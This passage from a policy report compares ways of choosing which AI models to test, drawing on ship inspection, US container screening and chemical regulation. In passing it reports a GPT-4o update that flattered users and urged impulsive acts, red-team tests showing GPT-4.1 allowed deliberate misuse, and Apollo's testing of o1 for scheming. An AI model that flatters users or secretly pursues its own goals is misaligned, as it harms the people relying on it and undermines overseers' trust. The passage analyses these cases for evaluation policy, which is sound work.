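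Mougan and colleagues are concerned with the burden on developers, but testing also burdens the programme's own staff. The sequence helps with both. However, it depends on a model's failure in a quick test being good evidence of safety, and AISI's work on computing budgets gives some reason to doubt this. A model that can't exploit a flaw in ten minutes may do so if it can work all night. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a sound method for weighing the information from a test against its burden.

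### How many dangerous systems a cheap test misses

Suppose a programme lists 200 systems, of which ten are dangerous, so the *base rate* is 5%. A screening test with a *sensitivity* of 80% flags eight of the ten dangerous systems. It also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, or 19 of 190.

The test flags 27 systems, of which fewer than a third are dangerous. The other 173 pass, including two dangerous ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%, which is useful but doesn't establish that the system is safe.

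The ten-person team from earlier in this report has 220 person-weeks a year for evaluations. If one person needs a day to screen each system, screening takes 40 person-weeks and leaves enough for 18 standard evaluations. If the team picks those 18 at random from the 27 flagged systems, it will evaluate 5.3 of the ten dangerous systems on average. It will miss two because screening didn't flag them and an average of 2.7 more because it runs out of time. Without screening, the team could do 22 standard evaluations, but if it picked systems at random from the whole list, it would evaluate only 1.1 dangerous ones on average.

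The team could make the test easier or harder to pass. The table compares the first version with two others, again with invented error rates.

| Screening test | Dangerous systems flagged, of 10 | Harmless systems flagged, of 190 | Dangerous systems that pass | Dangerous systems evaluated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags few systems | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| First version | 8 | 19 | 2 | 5.3 |
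| Flags many systems | 9 | 57 | 1 | 2.5 |

The version that flags many systems misses only one dangerous system, yet it leads to the worst result because the team has time for only 18 of the 66 flagged systems. A test that gives the model hints, like HonestCyberEval, may well have the same problem. Recording a score instead of a pass or fail would solve it by letting the team start with the highest-scoring systems. A team with more evaluators would have less need for scores and could handle more false alarms.

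The base rate also affects how many of the flagged systems are dangerous. If only two of the 200 systems were dangerous, the first version would flag about 20 harmless systems and, on average, 1.6 dangerous ones. Only about one flagged system in 13 would then be dangerous. Evaluators who found nothing in ten flagged systems might conclude that the test was useless, even though it was working as designed.

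A real test's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. For example, a test that gives models too little time will tend to miss the ones that do best with long reasoning, and repeating it with the same time limit won't find them.

### Access, safeguards and autonomy

Two models with the same hacking capabilities can carry very different risks if one is available only to 50 vetted companies and anyone can download the other. A programme can use the release plan to get a rough idea of access with little effort, and AISI included "expected accessibility" in its 2024 criteria. However, the plan can change, and someone who steals the model won't be bound by it.

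Safeguards are harder to assess, because evaluators need something close to the finished product. AI Luminate, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 categories. MLCommons keeps some prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. These failure rates are a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will encounter, but they don't show how long the safeguards would withstand an expert's attempts to bypass them. They are even less informative for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, so a programme should rank those models as if they had none.

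Autonomy is how much a system can do without human help. METR measures it by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The result depends on the tools the agent has during the test, and a customer may later give it better ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists access to tools, release strategy and human oversight among the sources of systemic risk.

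None of these proxies accounts for conditions outside the system. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Government institutes may know something about the number of people who want to do harm.

### The Joint Research Centre study's two-part trigger

Vanschoren proposes a way for the EU to combine some of these proxies when deciding which models pose a systemic risk. The first trigger is high general capability, and the second is a demonstrated tendency towards a specific harm, measured with safety benchmarks. The benchmarks should cover the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's code of practice: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reach would be a further criterion, covered in a separate study in the same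 Joint Research Centre collection.

The study isn't entirely clear on whether one trigger is enough. It recommends classifying models by a "combination" of the two, but it also describes safety benchmarks as useful because they can identify harmful models that aren't among the most capable. The second trigger would add little if it applied only to models that had already met the first, so it makes more sense to read the study as saying that either trigger is enough.

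To save money, Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model takes inexpensive capability tests and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations. A model that scores below a minimum level of capability and raises no concerns is generally exempt from further testing. The second tier has more demanding tests for specific risks. It applies to models above the minimum and to any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, regardless of its capability.

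This saving partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. Suppose a hobbyist trains a small model on virology papers and offers it as a study aid. It scores poorly on general tests, and it neither manipulates anyone nor resists control. Its evaluation would end after the first tier, with no test of its knowledge of pathogens, unless someone decided that a study aid belonged to a high-risk field. Adding short screening tests for biology and hacking to the first tier would catch some of these models with modest extra effort.

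### Ordinary harm that frontier tests don't cover

Even a perfect ranking by severe risk would leave out systems that do a great deal of ordinary harm. OpenAI provided an example in mid-April 2025, when it revised the framework it uses to assess severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The three remaining categories, listed in OpenAI's system card for the o3 and o4-mini models, were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

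On 14 April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by AllSides (2025). This claim was defensible because OpenAI released the stronger o3 the same week, but OpenAI (2025) also advertised GPT-4.1 as equal or superior to its GPT-4.5 Preview on many key capabilities. The exemption depended on OpenAI's own definition of a frontier model.

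SplxAI, a security vendor, ran more than 1,000 simulated tests on GPT-4.1. CyberScoop reports that the model was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had said customers would need to write more explicit instructions for GPT-4.1, but in SplxAI's tests OpenAI's recommended wording didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such faults, so the threefold figure needs an independent check.

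An evaluation for severe risks would not have tested for this fault. The routine safety tests in a system card might have come close to testing for it, because they usually check whether a model follows its instructions and refuses harmful requests. OpenAI may well have run these tests, since the missing card shows only that it didn't publish the results at launch. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, the company introduced a public page for safety results when it added the model to ChatGPT the following month.

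The second example, an update to GPT-4o, reached far more people. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April, and it made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and doubts, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

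OpenAI's behavioural tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction. By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI had seen the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

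OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. That autumn, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. If the share was the same earlier, about 750,000 such people used ChatGPT in a week. Not all of them would have used the new version of GPT‑4o, and nobody has published a count of those it harmed.

Ranking by number of users would have put this update at the top of the list, but ranking by risk would probably have left it out, because it was one of several revisions to a year-old model and brought no jump in capability. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced it either, so outside evaluators would have needed an agreement that covered minor updates. Even with one, the usual tests for hacking and biological weapons would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and let behaviour problems block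 a release.

Companion apps can do harm even with modest models, because their appeal lies mostly in personality and memory. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, but the alleged harm, emotional dependence that grew over months, does not require frontier capabilities. Vanschoren's simulated conversations might reveal some signs of such dependence, but they would have to imitate a long relationship with a vulnerable person, and the AlienChat case suggests that evaluators would need to test the whole app.

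In a comparable research case from 2026, which did not involve a released product, the language model mentioned earlier recommended urgent care much less often after fine-tuning. A frontier evaluation in biology would test whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen, but wouldn't normally test whether it tells a person with chest pain to go to hospital.

### The argument for concentrating on severe events

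A defender of the risk rule can accept all these cases and still want outside evaluators to spend their time on severe events. Developers can see much ordinary harm in their own data and correct it, as OpenAI did within days, but nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen that way. Developers also employ people who can test for flattery, but few of them have access to classified information about weapons or hostile states.

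OpenAI similarly says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that outside evaluators, including the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo, provide further checks for "key risks". For o1, Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and METR tested autonomy and the ability to do AI research.

The argument for ranking by risk is strong for biological weapons and large cyber attacks, where one mistake could do more harm than years of ordinary faults, but weaker for harm that develops slowly and in private. The faults in the GPT-4o update were conspicuous enough to show within a weekend, but dependence on a companion app may take months to appear. A company that profits from long conversations also has little reason to look for it.

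Outside testing for ordinary harm can also cost less than a study of biological risk. Testing a chatbot for flattery with simulated conversations requires no laboratory or security clearance. OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the update before its release, but the company overruled them because users liked the new version. An outside evaluator who could publish the result would have been harder to overrule.

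## What port inspection shows about inspecting by volume and by risk

AI testing is too new for anyone to know whether ranking systems by risk is a good way to choose which ones to test. Port inspectors have ranked ships and cargo for much longer, and they keep records of what they find. In 2011, European and Canadian ports dropped a quota based on the number of visiting ships and began ranking ships by risk. American customs officers also rank containers by risk, although Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring a scan of every container bound for the United States.

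The European and Canadian scheme is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), an agreement among maritime authorities. It has had 27 active members since Russia's suspension in 2022. Their inspectors board foreign ships and check safety equipment, pollution controls and the crew's working conditions. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship in port, and they can ban repeat offenders from the region.

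### From a quarter of the ships to all of them

Before 2011, each member country aimed to inspect 25% of the individual ships that called at its ports, according to UK P&I Club's *Paris MoU New Inspection Regime*. A country with 4,000 visiting ships needed to inspect 1,000 of them to meet this target, whatever their condition. A score called the Target Factor helped members choose ships, but Baird Maritime's *New port inspection regime for 2011* reports that members largely decided for themselves how often to inspect a particular ship.

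With national quotas, a ship's chance of inspection depends on its route. If each country had inspected a random quarter of the ships that called there, a ship that called at only one country in a year would have had a 25% chance of inspection, while one that called at four would have had a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4). A well-maintained container ship on a busy route was likely to be inspected more often than a poorly maintained coaster that always used the same two harbours. The Target Factor probably reduced this problem, but each country still had its own quota to fill.

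Members of the regime that began on 1 January 2011 share the goal of inspecting every ship that visits the region. Each member still contributes according to the number of individual ships it receives, as The Maritime Executive's *Paris MOU* describes, but risk now largely determines which ships its inspectors board. A common database, THETIS, records port calls and inspection results, so an inspection in Lisbon also counts in Gdańsk.

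### How the regime ranks ships

A ship's risk profile depends on its type and age, its flag (the country where the owner registered it), the performance of the company that runs it, and its record of faults and detentions. The database recalculates the profile every day, according to The Master Mariner's *Port State Control and New Inspection Regime*. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2018) explains the three risk classes, and the Danish Maritime Authority gives the inspection interval for each.

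| Class | Which ships | Interval between inspections | Inspections in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Five or more points in the risk calculator | Six months | 6 |
| Standard risk | All others | One year | 3 |
| Low risk | Meet every low-risk criterion and have had an inspection in the past 36 months | Three years | 1 |

Once the interval has passed, inspectors have to board the ship at its next port call. They can also board it earlier, for example after an accident or a warning from another port.

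Inspecting low-risk ships less often frees inspectors to check high-risk ships more often. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 ships has 100 that are high risk, 700 standard and 200 low risk. Inspecting every ship once a year would take 1,000 inspections. Under the graded intervals, the high-risk ships need 200 inspections a year, the standard ships 700 and the low-risk ships about 67. The total is about 967, even though inspectors check each high-risk ship twice a year instead of once.

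The flag part of the profile uses a published formula. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025, sets the allowable detention rate at 7%. A flag goes on the Black List if its ships have had clearly more detentions over three years than that rate would produce, after an allowance for bad luck. Ships flying the flag of the Comoros had 254 inspections in 2023–2025, so their limit was:

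(254 × 0.07) + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(254 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 25 detentions

Ships flying the Comoros flag had 59 detentions, and the Comoros is on the Black List in the "very high risk" group. Flags with clearly fewer detentions than a 7% rate would produce go on the White List, and those in between go on the Grey List.

Suppose a 20-year-old cargo ship flies the Comoros flag and belongs to a company with a poor record, and these facts give it exactly five points, which makes it high risk. Inspectors in Genoa board it on 1 March. Its next inspection is due from 1 September, so when it reaches Valencia on 12 September, the inspectors there have to board it. Over the winter, the company's other ships do well in their inspections, so the company's rating improves and this ship falls below five points. It is now standard risk, and its next inspection is due on 12 September, a year after the one in Valencia.

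The ship can't become low risk under its present flag, because low-risk ships need a flag that is on the White List and whose state has shown evidence of an audit under the International Maritime Organization's scheme. The owner could register it in Malta, which meets both conditions. That would improve the flag part of the profile but wouldn't change the ship's age, its company or its own record.

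### What inspectors have found since 2016

Paris MoU's members carry out about 45 inspections a day. In 2025 they inspected roughly 14,500 different ships, some of them more than once.

| Year | Inspections | Detentions | Detentions as a share of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,849 | 691 | 3.87% |
| 2017 | 17,928 | 698 | 3.89% |
| 2018 | 17,961 | 575 | 3.20% |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 536 | 2.99% |
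| 2020 | 13,169 | 387 | 2.94% |
| 2021 | 15,402 | 538 | 3.49% |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 739 | 4.27% |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 647 | 3.86% |
| 2024 | 16,509 | 666 | 4.03% |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |

The detention rate is well above its level in 2018 and 2019, the last two years before the pandemic, and Paris MoU is worried about this. But the rate was almost as high in 2016 and 2017. Inspectors are also recording more faults of all kinds, about 3.1 per inspection in 2025 compared with no more than 2.4 in any year from 2016 to 2019. Paris MoU looked for a single type of fault that explained the increase and didn't find one.

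Detention rates differ widely between flags. Ships registered in Cameroon, Tanzania and the Comoros had 209 inspections in 2025 and 57 detentions, a rate of 27%. Ships registered in Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest fleets, had 4,112 inspections and 208 detentions, a rate of 5%. At that rate, 209 inspections of Liberian and Panamanian ships would have led to about 11 detentions.

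A programme that ranked flags by risk and inspected only the worst three would still have missed 631 of the year's 688 detentions, or 92%, because most ships, including most unsafe ones, fly ordinary flags.

Detention rates also vary by ship type. General cargo ships accounted for a quarter of inspections and 41% of detentions. Passenger ships and ferries had a detention rate of 3%, below the average for all ships, though a fire on a full ferry could kill far more people than one on a small cargo ship. The detention rate measures how often inspectors find serious faults, not how much damage those faults could do, so ranking ships by detention rate alone would put too few ferries near the top.

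### What the regime can take credit for

Records seem to predict which ships will have serious faults. The three worst flags in 2025 already had detention rates of 24% to 26% in 2024. Some of this persistence may arise because the regime has inspectors search high-risk ships more thoroughly, so they find more faults. Records based on few inspections are also unreliable. Between 2024 and 2025, the detention rate fell from 19.5% to 9.8% for Belize-flagged ships and from 15% to 4% for livestock carriers.

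It is much harder to tell whether the regime made shipping safer, because a successful regime could raise or lower the detention rate. Suppose 40 of 1,000 ships have serious faults and inspectors check 400 at random. They will detain about 16, or 4% of those inspected. If better targeting then leads them to 24 of the 40, the rate rises to 6%. If owners respond by repairing their ships, so that only 27 still have serious faults, the same targeting finds about 16 and the rate returns to 4%, even though both the targeting and the fleet are much better than at the start.

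Comparisons with other regions don't settle the matter. The Tokyo MOU also uses risk profiles. Its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections, the most in the MOU's history, and a detention rate that fell while the Paris rate rose. Similar schemes started in the Black Sea and, according to UK Ship Register's *Indian Ocean MOU New Inspection Regime* (2018), in the Indian Ocean. Their spread shows that port authorities find risk profiles practical, but it isn't evidence that the profiles prevent accidents.

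Accidents would be the best measure, but the Paris annual statistics count inspections, faults, detentions and bans. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports the Tokyo organisation's view that a falling casualty rate, which correlates strongly with the detention rate, proves the success of its inspections. This correlation would be expected if inspections worked, but newer ships and better navigation equipment could also lower both rates, and the organisation is judging its own work.

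The worst ships may be missing from the figures. Paris MoU reports a growing problem with ships that operate outside legitimate oversight and pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Some use false flags or fraudulent certificates. Because the regime inspects only ships in port, a dangerous ship that stops calling there lowers the detention rate but is still dangerous at sea.

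The regime has improved how inspections are organised. Every visiting ship is due for inspection at some point, the worst ships are due most often, and good ships lose less time. It is still unclear how many accidents this has prevented.

### How American customs officers choose containers

About 13.4 million cargo containers arrived at American seaports in the 2011 fiscal year, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can look inside only a small fraction of them. Its main fear is that a container will hold a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. CBP considers this unlikely, but the damage could be enormous. Much of the public information about CBP's methods comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

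According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012), carriers have to send CBP a list of the cargo 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Since 2009, importers have also had to supply ten more facts, such as the country of origin, and carriers another two, including where each container sits on the ship.

A computer program called the Automated Targeting System then checks each shipment against a set of rules. One rule might cover a match with a known terrorist, and another a missing address. Each rule has a weight, and the system adds up the weights of the rules a shipment triggers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a missing address adds 15 points, an importer's earlier smuggling offence adds 40, and the limit for high risk is 50. A shipment that triggers both rules would score 55 points, which is above the limit.

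Officers must review the data on every medium- and high-risk shipment, and must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research removes the concern. They can also examine a shipment with a low score. Officers at all six units GAO visited treated the score as a starting point and relied on their own research for the final decision. For example, they might search the web for a company's address or find that a typing error caused a worrying score.

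Companies can have their shipments examined less often by joining the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a voluntary scheme whose members follow CBP's security rules. Members' shipments are more likely to receive low risk scores. This saves CBP work, but it also gives smugglers a reason to use a trusted company's shipments.

Officers scanned 4.13% of sea containers, about 550,000, with X-rays or gamma rays in 2011, slightly more than the agency's goal of 3.80%. About 99% of sea containers passed through radiation detectors before leaving an American port. The detectors are quick enough to use on nearly every container, while an X-ray image takes longer and somebody has to interpret it. "Inspecting 4%" therefore means checking nearly every container quickly and examining a small share more closely.

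### The law that required a scan of every container

In 2007 Congress required every US-bound container to be scanned at a foreign port before loading, with both radiation detectors and imaging equipment. The deadline was 1 July 2012. U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* allows repeated two-year extensions if at least two of six conditions apply. One condition is that the equipment raises too many false alarms, and another is that using it would seriously slow trade.

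CBP had already arranged trials at a few foreign ports. An earlier audit, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009), found that none of them had scanned all of its US-bound containers. Three small ports scanned between 54% and 86%, but they handled less than 3% of container shipments to the United States. Two larger ports, Hong Kong and Busan in South Korea, never kept their rate above 5%. Hong Kong stopped scanning after about 16 months, and Busan allowed it at only one of its eight terminals.

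Scanning equipment broke down, some images were too poor to use, and containers that arrived at the port by rail or from another ship were hard to route past a scanner. The law also didn't specify who would do the scanning or pay for it, although the work had to happen in countries where American law doesn't apply. The members of the World Customs Organization unanimously endorsed a resolution expressing concern about the requirement, and the European Parliament called for its repeal. Some governments suggested they might demand a scan of every American container in return.

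CBP officials disliked the law too, because it made them scan containers before judging which were risky. A congressional report quoted in FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* concluded that scanning every container wasn't feasible for the time being and that, even if it were, it would cost too much and displace other security work.

The government postponed the deadline to 2014. By then all but one of the trial ports had gone back to scanning only selected containers. The next homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline to 2016 and told Congress that he strongly opposed the requirement, according to Naylor Network. The requirement was still in the US Code in 2025.

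Congress passed a similar law for land crossings in 2021, requiring CBP to plan for scanning all vehicles and rail containers there by 2027. By February 2025 only 52 of 153 planned large scanners were fully working, according to MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment*, and staff shortages and breakdowns limited the use of installed scanners. FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away* reported in January 2026 that CBP was scanning 13% of passenger vehicles and 37% of commercial ones. These rates are far higher than at sea and were still rising. A 100% target may therefore help get equipment bought, even when nobody expects to meet it on time.

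### What auditors learned from random examinations

If CBP examined only the containers it suspected, it would never learn what was in the others. In 2004 GAO recommended a programme of random examinations that officers couldn't waive, so that CBP could compare the results with those from targeted examinations. CBP now has such a programme, in which it selects shipments at random and checks whether they comply with security and trade laws. GAO reviewed the sampling method and found it statistically sound.

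CBP took much longer to use the results. In 2006 GAO found that CBP still lacked the controls to give reasonable assurance that its targeting worked. CBP was selecting shipments at random by then, but it had no automated way to compare the findings with those from targeted examinations. It introduced a system for recording the findings in 2008, four years after the recommendation. Its records were already weak in 2004, when port officials told GAO that they inspected every high-risk container but the auditors doubted that CBP's data could confirm it.

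In CBP's later figures, the system had scored only 6.3% of examined shipments that contained a threat as high risk. The other 93.7% had medium or low scores, so officers found them in other ways, such as their own research or random checks. Among examined shipments without a threat, the system had scored 3.6% as high risk. Selecting 3.6% of all shipments at random would, on average, have included 3.6% of the threats, so the system did about 1.75 times as well as chance.

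These numbers may understate or overstate how well the system works. Nobody has ever found a weapon of mass destruction in a cargo container, so CBP counted finds that it considered similar to a terrorist threat. The system may be better at spotting real terrorist threats than these substitutes. But officers examine most high-risk shipments and few of the rest, so threats with low scores are more likely to be missed, and counting them would lower the 6.3%.

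GAO was more critical of how CBP managed the system. When CBP updated the rules in early 2011, it compared versions by how much work they would create at the ports, not by how well they identified threats. It then didn't measure the new version's performance for 18 months. It also hadn't set targets, so it couldn't tell whether 6.3% was bad enough to require a change. An earlier version had scored about 20%, but CBP had since changed how it measured performance, so the two figures couldn't be compared.

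### What AI programmes can copy

A new AI model has no inspection record, but its developer usually does. A programme could record whether the developer gave access on time, whether outside testers found serious faults that the developer's own tests had missed, and what went wrong after earlier releases. It could use this record to rate the developer and update the rating after each release or incident, much as the shipping database updates a ship's profile.

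Under the Paris MoU, a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years can't join the White List, so its ships can't be rated low risk. Kuwait's ships had 26 inspections and no detentions, and they still don't qualify. A low-risk ship must also have been inspected in the past 36 months. An AI programme could likewise treat an unknown developer as standard risk until it has tested some of that developer's models.

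Graded intervals would suit models already on the market. Suppose a programme follows 30 of them and retests five every six months, 15 every year and ten every three years. It would run about 28 light tests a year, which would take 85 of the ten-person team's 220 person-weeks for evaluations. But many models stay in use for less than three years, so retests would have to be more frequent or follow major updates.

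The flag figures support some minimum coverage of ordinary systems. If most unsafe ships fly ordinary flags, many harmful AI systems may likewise come from developers with average records, and a programme that tests only the highest-ranked systems won't find them. Cheap screening tests could provide that minimum, as the radiation detectors do for containers.

Inspectors in the Paris region also run campaigns on a single topic. From September to November 2024 they added questions about wages and employment contracts to their normal inspections. They checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 for at least one fault on that topic. An AI programme that specialises in weapons and hacking could similarly add a short test for flattery to all its evaluations for three months. It would already have access to the models, so the test would add little work.

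Port inspections also show how well private certifiers work. Many flag countries let specialised companies survey and certify their ships, and the Paris MoU counts the detentions for which such a company was partly responsible. DNV, one of the largest, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections over three years, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 and was rated "low". Now that AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors, a government tester could similarly count the serious faults each auditor missed.

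Customs officers also test their ranking with invented shipments. By May 2007 CBP had run about 26,000 of them through its system. An AI programme could run a similar test with real past cases, entering what was known about DeepSeek's R1 or the flattering update to GPT-4o a week before each was released and checking how high its ranking would have placed them. This would take an afternoon and need no developer's permission, but the programme would have to use only information it could have had at the time.

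### Where ships and AI models differ

Port inspectors carry out more than 16,000 inspections a year, enough to estimate a separate detention rate for each common type of ship. AISI has tested about 15 models a year. If all 15 came from one developer and AISI applied the Paris formula with its 7% limit, three serious failures could still be bad luck, and it would take four to show that the developer's failure rate was above the limit. An AI programme will have to rely more on judgement, and for many years it won't have enough results to check that judgement.

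Ship inspections are also more alike than AI evaluations. International conventions specify what inspectors should look for on every ship, and a check such as whether a fire door closes has a clear answer. AI evaluators have no agreed list of faults, and last year's tests may be too easy for this year's models. A good record is also less reassuring for a model than for a ship, because a developer can give a model new tools overnight, while a ship ages slowly between inspections.

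Ports also have more power. A ship that wants to unload in Rotterdam has to let inspectors on board, and they can stop it from leaving. The Paris MoU's members banned ships 45 times in 2023–2025, including 33 times after repeated detentions and 11 times because the ship hadn't gone to the agreed repair yard. AISI has no comparable power over developers, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed. An AI risk rating would have more effect if developers with bad ratings lost something as a result, such as government contracts or insurance.

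Port inspectors examine ships already in service, so if one has gone too long without an inspection, they can board it at its next port call. But a pre-deployment evaluation of an AI system must be done by the day of release.

The container law failed partly because millions of containers pass through hundreds of foreign ports. Only about 15 new AI models a year are near the frontier, so testing all of them is realistic, at least in terms of staff time. The law's other problems would remain, since many developers are abroad and somebody would have to pay for the testing.

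For severe events, container security is probably a better guide to AI evaluation than ship inspection. Ship inspectors find thousands of faults a year and can use them to correct their risk ranking, but customs officers have never found the weapon they fear most, so they can't correct theirs in the same way. An AI programme that ranks models by their potential to help with a biological attack has the same problem, with far fewer cases to learn from.

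## What chemical testing and nuclear safeguards show

Chemical regulators in the 1980s had nothing like the years of inspection results that European ports used when they began ranking ships by risk in 2011. Thousands of substances were already in everyday use, and many lacked even basic toxicity data. Regulators therefore started with the substances that companies made in the largest amounts. Nuclear inspectors also allocated much of their effort by quantity, based on how much nuclear material countries declared. Both groups later gave more weight to risk, and some countries under nuclear inspection objected.

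### Screening the largest chemicals first

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich countries, first developed common tests for new chemicals. According to the OECD, they then turned to "existing" chemicals, which had reached the market before governments required safety evaluations.

There were too many industrial chemicals to test at once. The United Nations Environment Programme and the International Council of Chemical Associations (UNEP and ICCA, 2020) estimate that companies worldwide sell 40,000 to 60,000 of them. About 6,000 of these make up more than 99% of the total volume, so a programme that tested those 6,000 would cover nearly all of the volume but only 10% to 15% of the chemicals.

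The OECD's High Production Volume programme covers chemicals that companies make or import in amounts above 1,000 tonnes a year in at least one member country or the EU. According to the encyclopedia entry *High Production Volume Chemicals*, the programme is based on the assumption that high production means high exposure. The usage rule for AI is based on a similar assumption about numbers of users.

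Testing began in 1989 with about 600 poorly understood chemicals. *OECD SIDS Voluntary Testing Program for International High Production Volume Chemicals* lists the basic data the programme called for on each one: its physical and chemical properties, what happens to it in the environment, and its effects on wildlife and human health. Governments chose which chemicals to screen by tonnage, then used the results to decide which were hazardous enough to need further testing.

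In late 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a larger programme, which challenged companies to publish basic hazard data on every chemical made or imported in amounts of at least one million pounds (about 454 tonnes) a year. The EPA put the number of these chemicals at about 2,800. A company "sponsored" a chemical by promising to supply its data. The deadline for publication was 2005, according to Environmental Defense (2004), a campaign group that helped design the programme.

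Companies eventually sponsored nearly 2,250 chemicals, about 1,390 directly and 860 through international programmes, according to EPA's *Related Programs*. That is a good result for a voluntary scheme, but in 2004 about 10% of the eligible chemicals still had no sponsor, according to Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). More than 700 other chemicals had passed the threshold since the programme began, and only about 100 of those had sponsors. The original list was out of date because it used production figures from 1990.

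The Environmental Defense Fund (2012) reported that hundreds of chemicals had never had a sponsor and that some sponsored chemicals still had incomplete data seven years after the deadline. The EPA had chosen its list by a clear rule but depended on companies to act on the list, much as AISI depends on developers for access.

### The tonnage bands of REACH

The EU's REACH regulation made data compulsory. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Existing substances had three registration deadlines, starting with the largest tonnages. The table shows these deadlines and ECHA's count of registered substances in June 2018, as reproduced by Little Pro (2018), a guide to chemical rules.

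| Tonnes a year per company | Deadline for existing substances | Substances registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | November 2010 | 2,278 |
| 100 to 1,000 | May 2013 | 3,517 |
| 10 to 100 | May 2018 | 3,957 |
| 1 to 10 | May 2018 | 5,908 |

The table leaves out substances registered under an older law and those that factories use up in making other chemicals. Including these substances, the total was about 21,550. ECHA had expected 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018), although companies submitted 88,300 dossiers, close to its forecast of 90,000.

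Registration took 11 years, an average of almost 2,000 substances a year. That pace was possible because 13,000 companies compiled the data, and because smaller amounts required less of it. Tonnage determined both when a substance was assessed and how thoroughly. GHS Pictograms' *REACH registration step by step* explains that a company registering less than ten tonnes supplies only the most basic data, while one registering more needs extra tests and a chemical safety report.

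ECHA's own staff examine far fewer dossiers. The law originally required them to check at least 5% of those in each tonnage band, a minimum that the EU raised to 20% in 2020. By the end of 2013 they had completed 1,130 checks, or 5.7% of the first-deadline dossiers for substances above 100 tonnes, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. About 70% of the checks covered only part of a dossier. ECHA chose some dossiers at random and others because they raised concerns. Once companies had supplied hazard data in order of tonnage, the agency could allocate its own time by risk.

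### What tonnage missed and why regulators used it

Suppose that each year a factory makes 5,000 tonnes of a mild solvent, and a small firm makes 800 kilograms of a carcinogen that its workers handle in open vats. REACH requires only the factory to register. The factory makes 6,250 times as much, but if the carcinogen is 100,000 times as harmful per kilogram and people absorb the same share of each, the carcinogen does 16 times as much harm.

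The regulation made an exception for some hazardous substances. Cyprus's Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018* says that substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm were due in 2010, even if a company made only one tonne a year. Substances very toxic to aquatic life were also due in 2010 if a company made at least 100 tonnes a year. Without the exception, companies making a few tonnes of a known carcinogen would have had until 2018.

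The exception applied only to substances already classified as hazardous. A company making three tonnes of an untested carcinogen had the latest deadline and the lightest data requirements, because nobody knew it was a carcinogen. Small amounts can also add up. If ten importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, nine tonnes enter the EU and none of the importers has to register it.

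Nobody knows exactly how many hazardous substances fall below the one-tonne threshold. H2Compliance's *REACH Registrations* (2014) repeats an early estimate that the EU used 100,000 substances, of which 30,000 exceeded the threshold. ECHA's *General Report for 2010* records that companies notified the agency of more than 100,000 substances classified as hazardous under a separate labelling law. Even if every substance registered by 2018 was among them, more than 78,000 were not registered. Many of these may be no worse than mild irritants, so the figure is weak evidence of how much serious harm the threshold misses.

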